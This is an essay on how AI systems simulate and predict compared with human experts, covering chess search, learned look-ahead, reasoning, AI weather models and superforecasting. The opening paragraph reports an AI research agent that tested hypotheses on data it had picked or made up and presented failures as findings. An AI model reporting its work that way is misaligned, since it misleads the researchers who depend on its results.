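Its judgement failed later. It dropped good hypotheses after small tests on data it had picked or made up, and presented the failures as findings. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. The Israeli general in Klein's example made a similar mistake.

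The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. But blind review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they haven't yet tested the models that came out later in 2026.

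The results fit the idea that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. But the open-ended questions were also longer and newer than the automatically scored tasks, and either difference could explain the failures. A fairer test would match the tasks for length and novelty and vary only how easily someone can check the result.

If checking is the main obstacle, a program that could reliably tell good research from bad might remove it, because developers could use its verdicts as rewards in training. The agent had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. Its own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in some 15 rounds of revision, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewing might lead to rapid progress, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would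 have looked just as accurate.

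## Simulation in AI systems compared with experts

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained can find good moves without trying them out, but it learned to do so from Stockfish, a program that searches through possible moves. AlphaZero did not learn from another program. It used pattern recognition to guide its search and the results of that search to improve its pattern recognition, much as a chess master does.

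### How AlphaZero decides what to examine

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, higher for more promising moves. It also estimates how the game will end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program uses both in its search. In each simulation, the program follows a sequence of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before. The network estimates the outcome from that position, and the program adds the estimate to a running average for every move in the sequence. During training, it ran 800 simulations for each move it played.

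At every step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of:

Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

- Q is the average judgement of the positions the program has reached through this move, from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Untried moves start at 0.
- P is the probability the network gave the move at first sight.
- N is the number of earlier simulations that continued from this position, and n is how many of those followed this move.
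- c sets how much P counts relative to Q. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, print the full rule, in which c starts at 1.25 and rises only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

Take the queen capture from the first section, in the version where a black bishop in the far corner can take the queen. Suppose the program is choosing between this capture and a quiet move:

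| Simulations so far | Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 4 | Queen takes knight | 0.60 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 2/4 = 1.10 |
| N = 4 | Quiet move | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.75 |
| N = 100 | Queen takes knight | 0.40 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.40 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 10/61 = 0.56 |
| N = 100 | Quiet move | 0.55 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 10/41 = 0.61 |

The program first follows the capture because it looks good. By the hundredth simulation it has found the bishop's reply, the capture's average has dropped, and the quiet move has the higher score. If the averages then stayed the same, the program would try the capture again after about 33 more simulations, because √N keeps growing while the capture's n doesn't. A master, by contrast, may never look again at a move they have rejected. After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move it followed most often.

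The search still depends heavily on recognition. If the network gives the winning move a probability of only 0.001, the move's score after 800 simulations is about 0.04, so the program won't have tried it even once if the other moves average 0.5.

After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to how often the search explored each move, so the next search starts with better estimates of which moves are promising. The program needs the rules of the game and a clear result at the end, but no person or other program has to supply good moves.

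In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware, so the result alone doesn't show which method was better, but the difference in positions examined shows how much searching good recognition can save.

AlphaZero also averages its evaluations of many positions, so some of the errors cancel out. Stockfish assumes the best reply at every turn, which means a single badly wrong evaluation can determine its move.

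A recent improvement to Leela Chess Zero, which works like AlphaZero, supports the view that better recognition makes search more effective. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network that, without search, plays better than earlier networks. When its developers put it into the full program, which uses search, the program also became stronger. Gobet had suggested separating recognition from search in this way.

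AlphaZero narrows its choices like a master, but it examines 80,000 positions per second, far more than any master can. Sotala's prediction that AI could run larger simulations than human experts has clearly come true in chess. But chess is unusually easy to simulate because its rules are exact.

### Searching without the rules

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, doesn't use the rules in its search. It learns a world model from play and searches inside that model. The model has three parts:

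1. The first part turns what the program observes, such as the board or the latest images from a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third part takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising and how well things will go from there.

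MuZero simulates three moves by applying the second part three times. It uses the same rule as AlphaZero to choose which moves to follow. Training compares the model's predictions for five steps ahead with what happened in the game and what the search recommended, and adjusts all three parts together.

A hidden state only has to contain the information needed to predict rewards, results and good actions, so it need not resemble a board or a screen. A fire commander's mental picture of a burning building similarly leaves out irrelevant details, such as the wallpaper.

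Using its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly surpassed it in Go. MuZero also played 57 Atari video games, where its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. But it trained on 20 billion frames, which would take a person more than ten years to play without a break. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was still about seven times the human score. However, Schrittwieser and colleagues didn't compare it with people who had practised for 39 days.

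MuZero's results also show when more simulation helps. In Go, the researchers trained it with searches that took about a tenth of a second, but its play kept improving as they extended the search to ten seconds per move. It did as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the real rules. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100 simulations. The researchers suspect that MuZero's model of these games was less accurate. If so, a system with a poor model of a negotiation wouldn't gain much from simulating it in more detail.

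Negotiations and fires also have features that MuZero wasn't built for. Its model predicts one result for each action, while a real action may have several. Its developers didn't apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Trading training for search

A chess player can study more before a tournament or think longer during the games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how programs can similarly trade training for search during play. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and then had them play each other with different amounts of search.

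On a 9-by-9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. At that rate, a program that examines 34 positions per move would play about as well as one that examines 510 but was trained with a tenth of the computation.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. He explains the result by noting that search only has to solve the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But training is done once and search is repeated at every move, so heavy training makes sense if the program will play many games.

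The exact ratio may not apply elsewhere, because Hex on a small board has known rules and is simple enough that the best programs played almost perfectly. Still, the exchange fits Kasparov's results against teams of grandmasters.

### Networks that look ahead without being told to

A network that plays without search might still look ahead while computing its move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's network. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve without search but a weaker version couldn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

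Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board. The researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how much less likely the network was to choose the right move. The square where the rook would land two half-moves later was unusually important. In one layer, replacing its numbers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important unrelated square, the average effect was equivalent to a drop to about 37%.

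They also cut a single connection, which carried information from the rook's future square back to the knight's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the right move's probability from, say, 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a small program that used the network's internal numbers to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply, and it was 92% accurate.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in such puzzles. But the researchers chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

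Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how much further ahead the same network looks. He found traces of moves up to the seventh half-move, although the traces were weak by then. In puzzles with two good continuations, the network represented both. When he disturbed the squares that mattered for one, it often switched to the other. How far and how clearly it looked ahead depended on the type of position, so it probably hasn't learned one general method of search.

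The result makes it harder to separate pattern recognition from simulation. Training rewarded the network only for good moves and accurate judgements, yet it learned to represent what would happen next. A human master who sees a move "at once" may be doing something similar.

### Finding the right move and playing another

A network that looks ahead may not use the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have produced if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the right move but the final layer gave a different one. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

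About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The researchers suspected that the last layers were favouring safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 it had previously solved.

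*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a mistake by another Leela network. White could checkmate with the queen in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers trace the mistake to an overemphasis on defending a pawn.

Strong human players make a similar mistake in the Einstellung effect, when a familiar idea keeps them from a better one. Simulation could help in both cases. In 97% of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, the network estimated a better result after the right move than after the move it chose, so comparing those two positions would have been enough to correct the choice. With enough search, the full program did find the solutions, although the last layer's preference for safety made this take longer.

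### Reasoning in writing

A language model also has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing the next piece of text. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a study of language models, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that this gives the model a kind of loop, because its output comes back as input even though its network only passes information forward.

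The steps can also describe events. A model planning a negotiation might write down an opening offer, the reply it expects and what it would say next. If the result looks bad, it can go back and try another offer. A fire commander does much the same when he imagines his crew carrying out a plan and changes the plan when he finds a flaw.

AlphaZero's search has an advantage over a language model's step-by-step reasoning because the rules of the game guarantee that each position it considers follows from the one before. A language model has no such guarantee, and any mistake it doesn't correct becomes part of the input for all later steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects its mistakes, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being right throughout. Longer reasoning therefore helps only if the model also corrects enough of its mistakes.

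The steps a model writes out aren't a reliable record of how it reaches its answer. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier research in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. Chess players' accounts of their own intuition are unreliable in the same way.

Developers can also use extra computation to let a model try a problem several times. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one right answer. If a program can then check the answers and select a right one, the overall chance of success is 89%, but picking one of the ten at random leaves it at 20%.

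Choosing the most common answer from many attempts works only if the model produces the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it never generates the right approach, even a thousand attempts won't help. AlphaZero fails in the same way when its network assigns the winning move a probability so low that the search never tries it.

Extra computation should therefore help most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Sandmann and colleagues compare a reasoning model to the network that guides Leela's search. The model suggests steps, and training rewards chains of steps that lead to a correct answer. Like AlphaZero's network, the model can then recognise more of what it previously had to work out.

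### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, but he didn't know what force produces them. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the orbits, and it also applies to moons and falling apples. A neural network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Newton's law, or only patterns that hold for the orbits in its training data.

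*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test of whether a network that predicts planetary motion has learned Newtonian mechanics. The researchers gave the network a small amount of new information and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions of the forces on planets should have followed Newton's law, under which the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

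The network predicted the orbits very accurately, but it got the forces wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they found a nonsensical law.

Even if the network contains the right law in a form the test didn't detect, that law is of little use when the network can't apply it to a closely related question. The researchers also found that models with better results on such tests did better after further training on new tasks that depend on the same laws.

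People also predict well without a correct theory. A commander can foresee how a fire will spread without knowing the equations for heat and airflow. His predictions are most likely to fail in a building unlike any he has seen, just as KataGo failed on ring-shaped groups. Accuracy on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that a person or program could simulate an unfamiliar one.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models lack a model of how the world will respond to an action, which planning requires. The orbit study indirectly supports his argument by showing that a network can predict sequences well without learning the laws behind them. But that network was trained on orbits, so its failure to learn those laws doesn't show what a language model has learned from vast amounts of text.

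MuZero complicates LeCun's case because its model is also far from a full description of the world but is good enough for planning. A model for planning only has to be right about what matters for the decision. But MuZero had the advantage of trying actions and seeing the results. A language model learns much about actions from text about what people did, which often doesn't show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

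### Is a context window a working memory?

A modern language model can take in hundreds of pages at once, while a person can hold about three or four chunks in visual working memory. If the context window is the model's working memory, then AI systems already have a much larger one than people do, as Sotala expected they could.

A context window is like a pile of notes on a desk. A person could look up any detail in the notes but could think about only a few at once. To find out how much of its context a model can use at one time, researchers have to study its internal computations.

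Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They started from global workspace theory, which Sotala also drew on to illustrate parallel attention. They searched for concepts the model was ready to put into words, in order to find something in it like the information that the brain broadcasts to all its parts.

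For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the model's internal numbers would affect the words it produces, immediately or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts so that a concept would count only if the model was generally disposed to mention it, not just in one text. They call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

The model used the J-space for more than speaking. When the researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared there. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish text, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". When asked what language the text was in, the model answered "French", and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it went on writing in fluent Spanish, so this more automatic skill didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers suppressed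 the J-space, the model could still write fluently but became worse at complex reasoning.

Dehaene and Naccache report that the J-space holds only about 25 concepts at once, and many of these are different aspects of the same thing. A later analysis found only about six coherent ideas, usually one or two in each layer. When the model had to hold a concept while doing arithmetic, its performance dropped moderately. This task resembles operation span, a test of human working memory in which people remember letters while checking sums.

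If these estimates are right, the model can hold slightly more ideas at once than a person can. But an "idea" in the J-space and a chunk in human memory are different units. A chess master's largest chunks contain 14 or 15 pieces, so the two capacities may not be close.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim the model works like a brain. Their method mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, so it may miss others. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and activity keeps circulating, but the model only passes information forward. Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space settles quickly on one interpretation when the evidence is ambiguous, but they think the sudden, competitive entry seen in people has yet to be fully demonstrated in the model. They developed the brain theory that inspired the study, so they are well placed to compare the model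 with the brain, but they also have an interest in seeing their theory confirmed.

The study also leaves open whether the model has subjective experiences. More importantly for Sotala's argument, it didn't test whether a larger workspace would improve the model's simulations.

A large context window can still make up for a small workspace, because the model can reread ideas that its workspace no longer holds. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. People gain from written notes too, but they can't reread hundreds of pages before every move. The advantage Sotala expected from a larger working memory may therefore come partly from fast access to very good notes.

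### Many streams at once

Sotala also expected AI to follow several lines of thought in parallel. AlphaZero did something like this when it learned chess. It played games on about 5,000 processors at once and trained a single network on all the games. It played 44 million games in nine hours, or roughly 1,400 per second. What the network learned from one game was soon available in all the others, whereas human players have to explain their discoveries to each other.

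These games were easy to run in parallel because none had to wait for another, but a search is harder to divide. In the example with the queen capture, the rule selects the quiet move after 100 simulations. If ten processors started the next simulation at once from the same numbers, they would all follow the same path and examine the same position. A programmer can prevent this by counting each visit when it starts, but some processors will then examine moves that the rule would have skipped if the others' results had been available.

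*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that Leela's network also evaluates different candidate moves in parallel, along largely separate pathways. But these pathways are all part of one quick judgement, while Sotala imagined streams that would each investigate a separate question.

Several copies of a language model come closer to his proposal. Each copy has its own workspace, so one can study Saudi Arabia's finances without another's work on oil demand interfering. But the copies have to share their findings, and the amount of reading grows quickly as copies are added. If ten copies each write a two-page report and read everyone else's, they read 180 pages in total. Twenty copies would read 760.

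A supervising copy can read all the reports so that the other copies don't have to, and for twenty copies that is only 40 pages. But it still has to work out what the reports mean together, and its workspace is no larger than the other copies'. The AI agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble drawing conclusions from its experiments, so more copies running more experiments would probably not have helped.

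## Forecasting and the limits of prediction

A chess program starts its search with an exact record of the position, but weather forecasters never have an exact record of the atmosphere. Their instruments cover only part of it and measure it imperfectly, so each forecast starts with small errors that grow from day to day. Anderson and Lawrence base their argument for a limit to useful intelligence partly on this growth of errors.

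### What a better start buys

In the simplest account, an error grows at a constant rate:

e(t) = e₀·exp(λt)

Here e₀ is the initial error, t is the time since the start, and λ is the growth rate. Suppose a temperature forecast starts out 0.1 degrees wrong, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once it is 3.2 degrees wrong. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, or ten days. If better instruments cut the initial error to 0.01 degrees, the forecast lasts 16.6 days. Every tenfold cut in the initial error adds the same ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 days, so a further cut to 0.001 degrees would add another 6.6 days.

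Forecasters therefore need ten times the precision each time they extend a forecast by the same few days. Sotala acknowledges that predicting further ahead often requires exponentially more measurements.

The gain also depends heavily on how quickly errors double. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the well-known two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report about an early computer model, in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, a tenfold cut in initial error would add 16.6 days. Vonich and Hakim also ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from pairs of almost identical starting states. The differences between the resulting forecasts doubled about once a day, which would reduce the gain to 3.3 days.

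In the real atmosphere, the formula fails for both large and very small errors. Large errors stop growing because a forecast can't get much worse than using the weather from a random day in the same season. Very small errors grow faster than the formula predicts because thunderclouds and gusts change much more quickly than large weather systems, and errors in them then spread to larger scales. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

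Each improvement in the starting data extends a weather forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold cut in the initial error added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, halving each time, the total gain would never reach ten days. Physical simulations suggest that useful forecasts for the middle latitudes now reach about ten days ahead, and that a tenfold cut in the initial error would extend them to about 15.

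### Weather models that learn from the past

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates from physical laws how the air in each cell will change. It must represent anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, with approximations that people have worked out.

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes in the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input. It is a world model in the sense of the earlier sections, except that nobody acts in it.

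Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models beat the best physical models on a wide range of common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading weather services have begun to use them. Their success is striking because they rely on learned patterns, while physical models embody decades of work by experts who understand the atmosphere.

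Sceptics had a reason to think it impossible to forecast the weather from past records without using physics, since one estimate was that this would take 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that the forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today and predict whatever followed it. The atmosphere has so many variables that a close match almost never occurs. Neural networks don't need one, because they learn how weather develops in general and can apply what they learned in one region to another. An argument that a task is impossible may therefore rule out only one method of doing it.

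The advantage doesn't extend to all weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI models failed to forecast unprecedented extremes, and one in which physical models did better on record-breaking weather. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) leaves open whether the recent gains extend to extreme heat two weeks ahead. A model's average score depends mostly on ordinary days, so it can be a poor guide for a city preparing for a heatwave.

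AI weather models can also become unstable when they run for longer than the forecasts they were built for. For *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year. In some runs, values grew without limit. Some drifted away from realistic weather, and some lost the seasonal cycle. The stable models tended to smooth away small disturbances, while the unstable ones amplified them.

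### Better forecasts from less detail

AI weather models also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting state of a physical model, the differences between forecasts grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In typical AI models, small differences grew at the same modest rate as large ones.

The researchers suspected that the cause was the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested the idea on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables representing large weather systems and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained some networks only on the slow variables at widely spaced times, and others on all the variables at every time step.

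The networks given all the data behaved more like the real system, in that small errors grew rapidly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. In the networks with the coarsest data, errors in the slow variables grew at only about an eighth of the true rate. This means λ in the formula was about an eighth as large, so the same improvement in the starting data would add about eight times as much forecasting time.

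The researchers found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei that consists of four separate networks. The network that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that predicts a single hour at a time gave them for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the hourly network takes 24 steps a day and can add a new error at each one. In the artificial system, however, networks that took the shortest steps but were never given the fast variables still lacked the butterfly effect, so short steps alone don't produce it.

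Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without simulating the small processes and inheriting their errors.

These results complicate Sotala's expectation that AI will predict better by running larger simulations, because AI moved ahead in weather forecasting partly by leaving out detail. That detail may still matter for some purposes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether its absence partly explains why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes.

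### Thirty days of weather, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether forecasts could reach far beyond two weeks from a nearly perfect starting state. To find such states, they used GraphCast to make a two-day forecast from the recorded weather and compared it with what had happened. They then reduced the error in many small steps, as in training, but adjusted the starting state rather than GraphCast's weights. They repeated this with forecasts extended by three days at a time, each time beginning with the starting state they had already improved.

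They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. Ten days ahead, the average squared error fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the procedure to 32 days. By a common standard, these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, about twice as long as the supposed limit.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. If these states exist, forecasters could in principle look for ways to find them in advance.

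However, the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes as well as errors in the recorded weather. If GraphCast always moves storms slightly too far east, for example, starting them slightly too far west will improve its forecasts but make the starting state less accurate. The researchers therefore gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, and its error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of that gap may exist because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted information, but the rest suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

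In a second study of this problem, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's weights to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. At least some of these corrections must attribute the error to the wrong source, but the quality of the fit doesn't reveal which.

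The researchers then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. This raised Pangu-Weather's average improvement from 14% to 21%, while the improvement GraphCast got from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%. Testing the changes on Pangu-Weather as well had apparently filtered out many that only compensated for GraphCast's mistakes, but it could not filter out changes that compensated for mistakes both models share.

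When the researchers adjusted the weights separately for each day, the error fell by 87%. With that much freedom, a model may just be fitting that particular stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim now say this possibility casts doubt on their earlier view that the 30-day forecasts showed the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought. The two-week limit remains open to question, but their work doesn't overturn it.

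Even if the limit holds, AI has still overtaken physical models within it. Sotala replied to Lawrence that a limit may be real without people being close to it. AI's progress so far supports his point for the weather, though the remaining room for improvement is modest. Extending useful forecasts from 10 days to 15 would make them much more valuable, but next month's weather would still be unknown.

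### How to score a forecast

Political forecasters have no equations for the events they predict, and they usually state their forecasts as probabilities. A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, she may have been wrong or unlucky. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and compare the average scores.

The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened. In the version that runs from 0 to 2, one takes the difference for each possible outcome, squares it, and adds up the squares. The superforecaster who considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production gave "no" an 80% chance and "yes" 20%. The answer was no, so his score was

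(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

Had the Saudis agreed to the cut, he would have scored 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. Lower scores are better. (Some researchers use a scale from 0 to 1, on which all these numbers are half as large.)

The score rewards honesty. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. Her expected score is

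2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

A forecaster who knows p can remove the first term by reporting it, but she can't remove the second without learning something new about the event. For an event with a true probability of 80%, even the best possible forecaster would score 0.32 on average.

A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can score better than an excellent one with hard questions, so a fair comparison has to use the same questions and the same dates.

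### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Typical questions were whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date, or whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile by then. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. It called its most accurate participants superforecasters.

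According to Sotala, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. A forecaster who always gave 65% to the outcome that occurred would score 0.25, and one who always gave it 57% would score 0.37. The first-year gap probably overstates the difference in skill, because the project selected superforecasters for their results, and some of the top performers in any one year are lucky.

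A second year with new questions is a better test. Sotala, citing Mellers and colleagues, reports that the superforecasters' score improved to 0.07. That figure needs more caution than he gives it. Any forecast on the wrong side of 50% scores at least 0.5. Sotala also reports that the project's best method of combining everyone's forecasts was on the right side 86% of the time. The other 14% would add at least 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07 to its average score, even if every other forecast had been perfect. Superforecasters could reach 0.07 only by choosing the right side more often than the best combined forecast, or by answering easier questions. Sotala gives no second-year score for the other participants, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from skill.

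Teams did better than individuals with similar training, by 0.05 to 0.10 at the end of the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 at the end of the second. Because the project assigned people at random, this is good evidence that working together helped. It is weaker evidence that AI would gain even more from parallel streams of attention, because team members know different things, while copies of one program may all have the same information.

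Many people know the project for the claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Sotala warns that nobody has published official figures on the analysts. The claim goes back to the Washington Post's David Ignatius, who wrote that a project participant had told him superforecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst. The intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it, though Tetlock has said he believes it.

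### Did superforecasters run larger simulations?

Bill Flack, a superforecaster, had to predict whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, which would suggest that somebody had poisoned him. As Sotala recounts in his draft, Flack first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed the ways it could have got there. Israel or Palestinian enemies could have poisoned Arafat, or someone could have contaminated the body later to incriminate Israel. He also noticed that two European teams were testing the remains and that a positive result from either would be enough.

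Considering several explanations improves a forecast. Suppose the three explanations had independent chances of 10%, 5% and 5%. The chance that at least one was true would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 19%, nearly double the 10% estimate of someone who considered only Israel. AI could follow the same procedure, using one of Sotala's parallel streams for each explanation.

Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Some spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala draws the bolder conclusion that slightly larger simulations could bring dramatic gains in prediction.

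But nobody counted how many factors superforecasters considered. If they considered only slightly more than other forecasters, the extra factors may explain little of their success. They may have chosen better factors, weighed them more consistently, followed the news more closely, or known more about how often such events happen. In the lens model, a judge can become much more accurate without using any new cues. These explanations fit the evidence at least as well as the idea that superforecasters ran larger mental simulations.

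"Three times as far ahead" may also reflect only a small advantage in skill. We can't tell how large the advantage is without knowing how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead. If the average score gets worse by only 0.01 for every additional 100 days, a forecaster who is better by just over 0.02 at every distance will do better at 300 days than her rivals do at 100. If scores get worse by 0.10 per 100 days, she needs an advantage of more than 0.20.

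Sotala also suggests that AI could make finer distinctions between probabilities than superforecasters do, by considering more possibilities. Superforecasters thought about whether an event had a 3% or a 4% chance, and their forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5%. However, if the true chance is 3%, saying 5% worsens the expected score by only 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. Such precision may matter to an insurer, but it can't account for much of the gap between superforecasters and other people.

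Sotala cites Tetlock and Dan Gardner's estimate that forecasts of political events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and approach chance at three to five years. Kahneman and Klein illustrated why long-range prediction is hard with a thought experiment in which the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao produced girls instead. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

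Tetlock and Gardner reply that forecasters can still be useful after a surprise. They doubt that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but think superforecasters could have predicted whether the Taliban would then hand over Osama bin Laden. Sotala makes a similar point that AI could keep revising its plans as events unfold, though this helps little when the surprise itself causes most of the damage.

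### AI enters the tournaments

Testing AI on past events is risky because a language model may have read about the outcome during training. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. Some of its questions, such as whether two countries will sign an agreement by a certain date, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates others, such as whether a share price will be higher in a month, from regularly updated data.

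These two kinds of question test different abilities. To predict a share price or a temperature series, it helps to know how much such numbers usually move, and a simple statistical formula may do well. Predicting whether two governments will sign an agreement requires some understanding of what they want. A good average score across both kinds could hide a weakness in one.

Questions from prediction markets come with a crowd forecast. A program that copies the crowd's probability will be as accurate as the crowd, even if it contains no information about politics. To measure a model's own skill, researchers have to withhold the crowd forecast or check whether the model improves on it.

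When ForecastBench first appeared in 2024, superforecasters were more accurate than the best language models, but the field has changed quickly since then. The first report of an AI system winning a seasonal Metaculus Cup came in September 2026. Entrants in the cup predict current events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The system competed against people who had chosen to enter, in a field that, unlike chess, has no exact rules.

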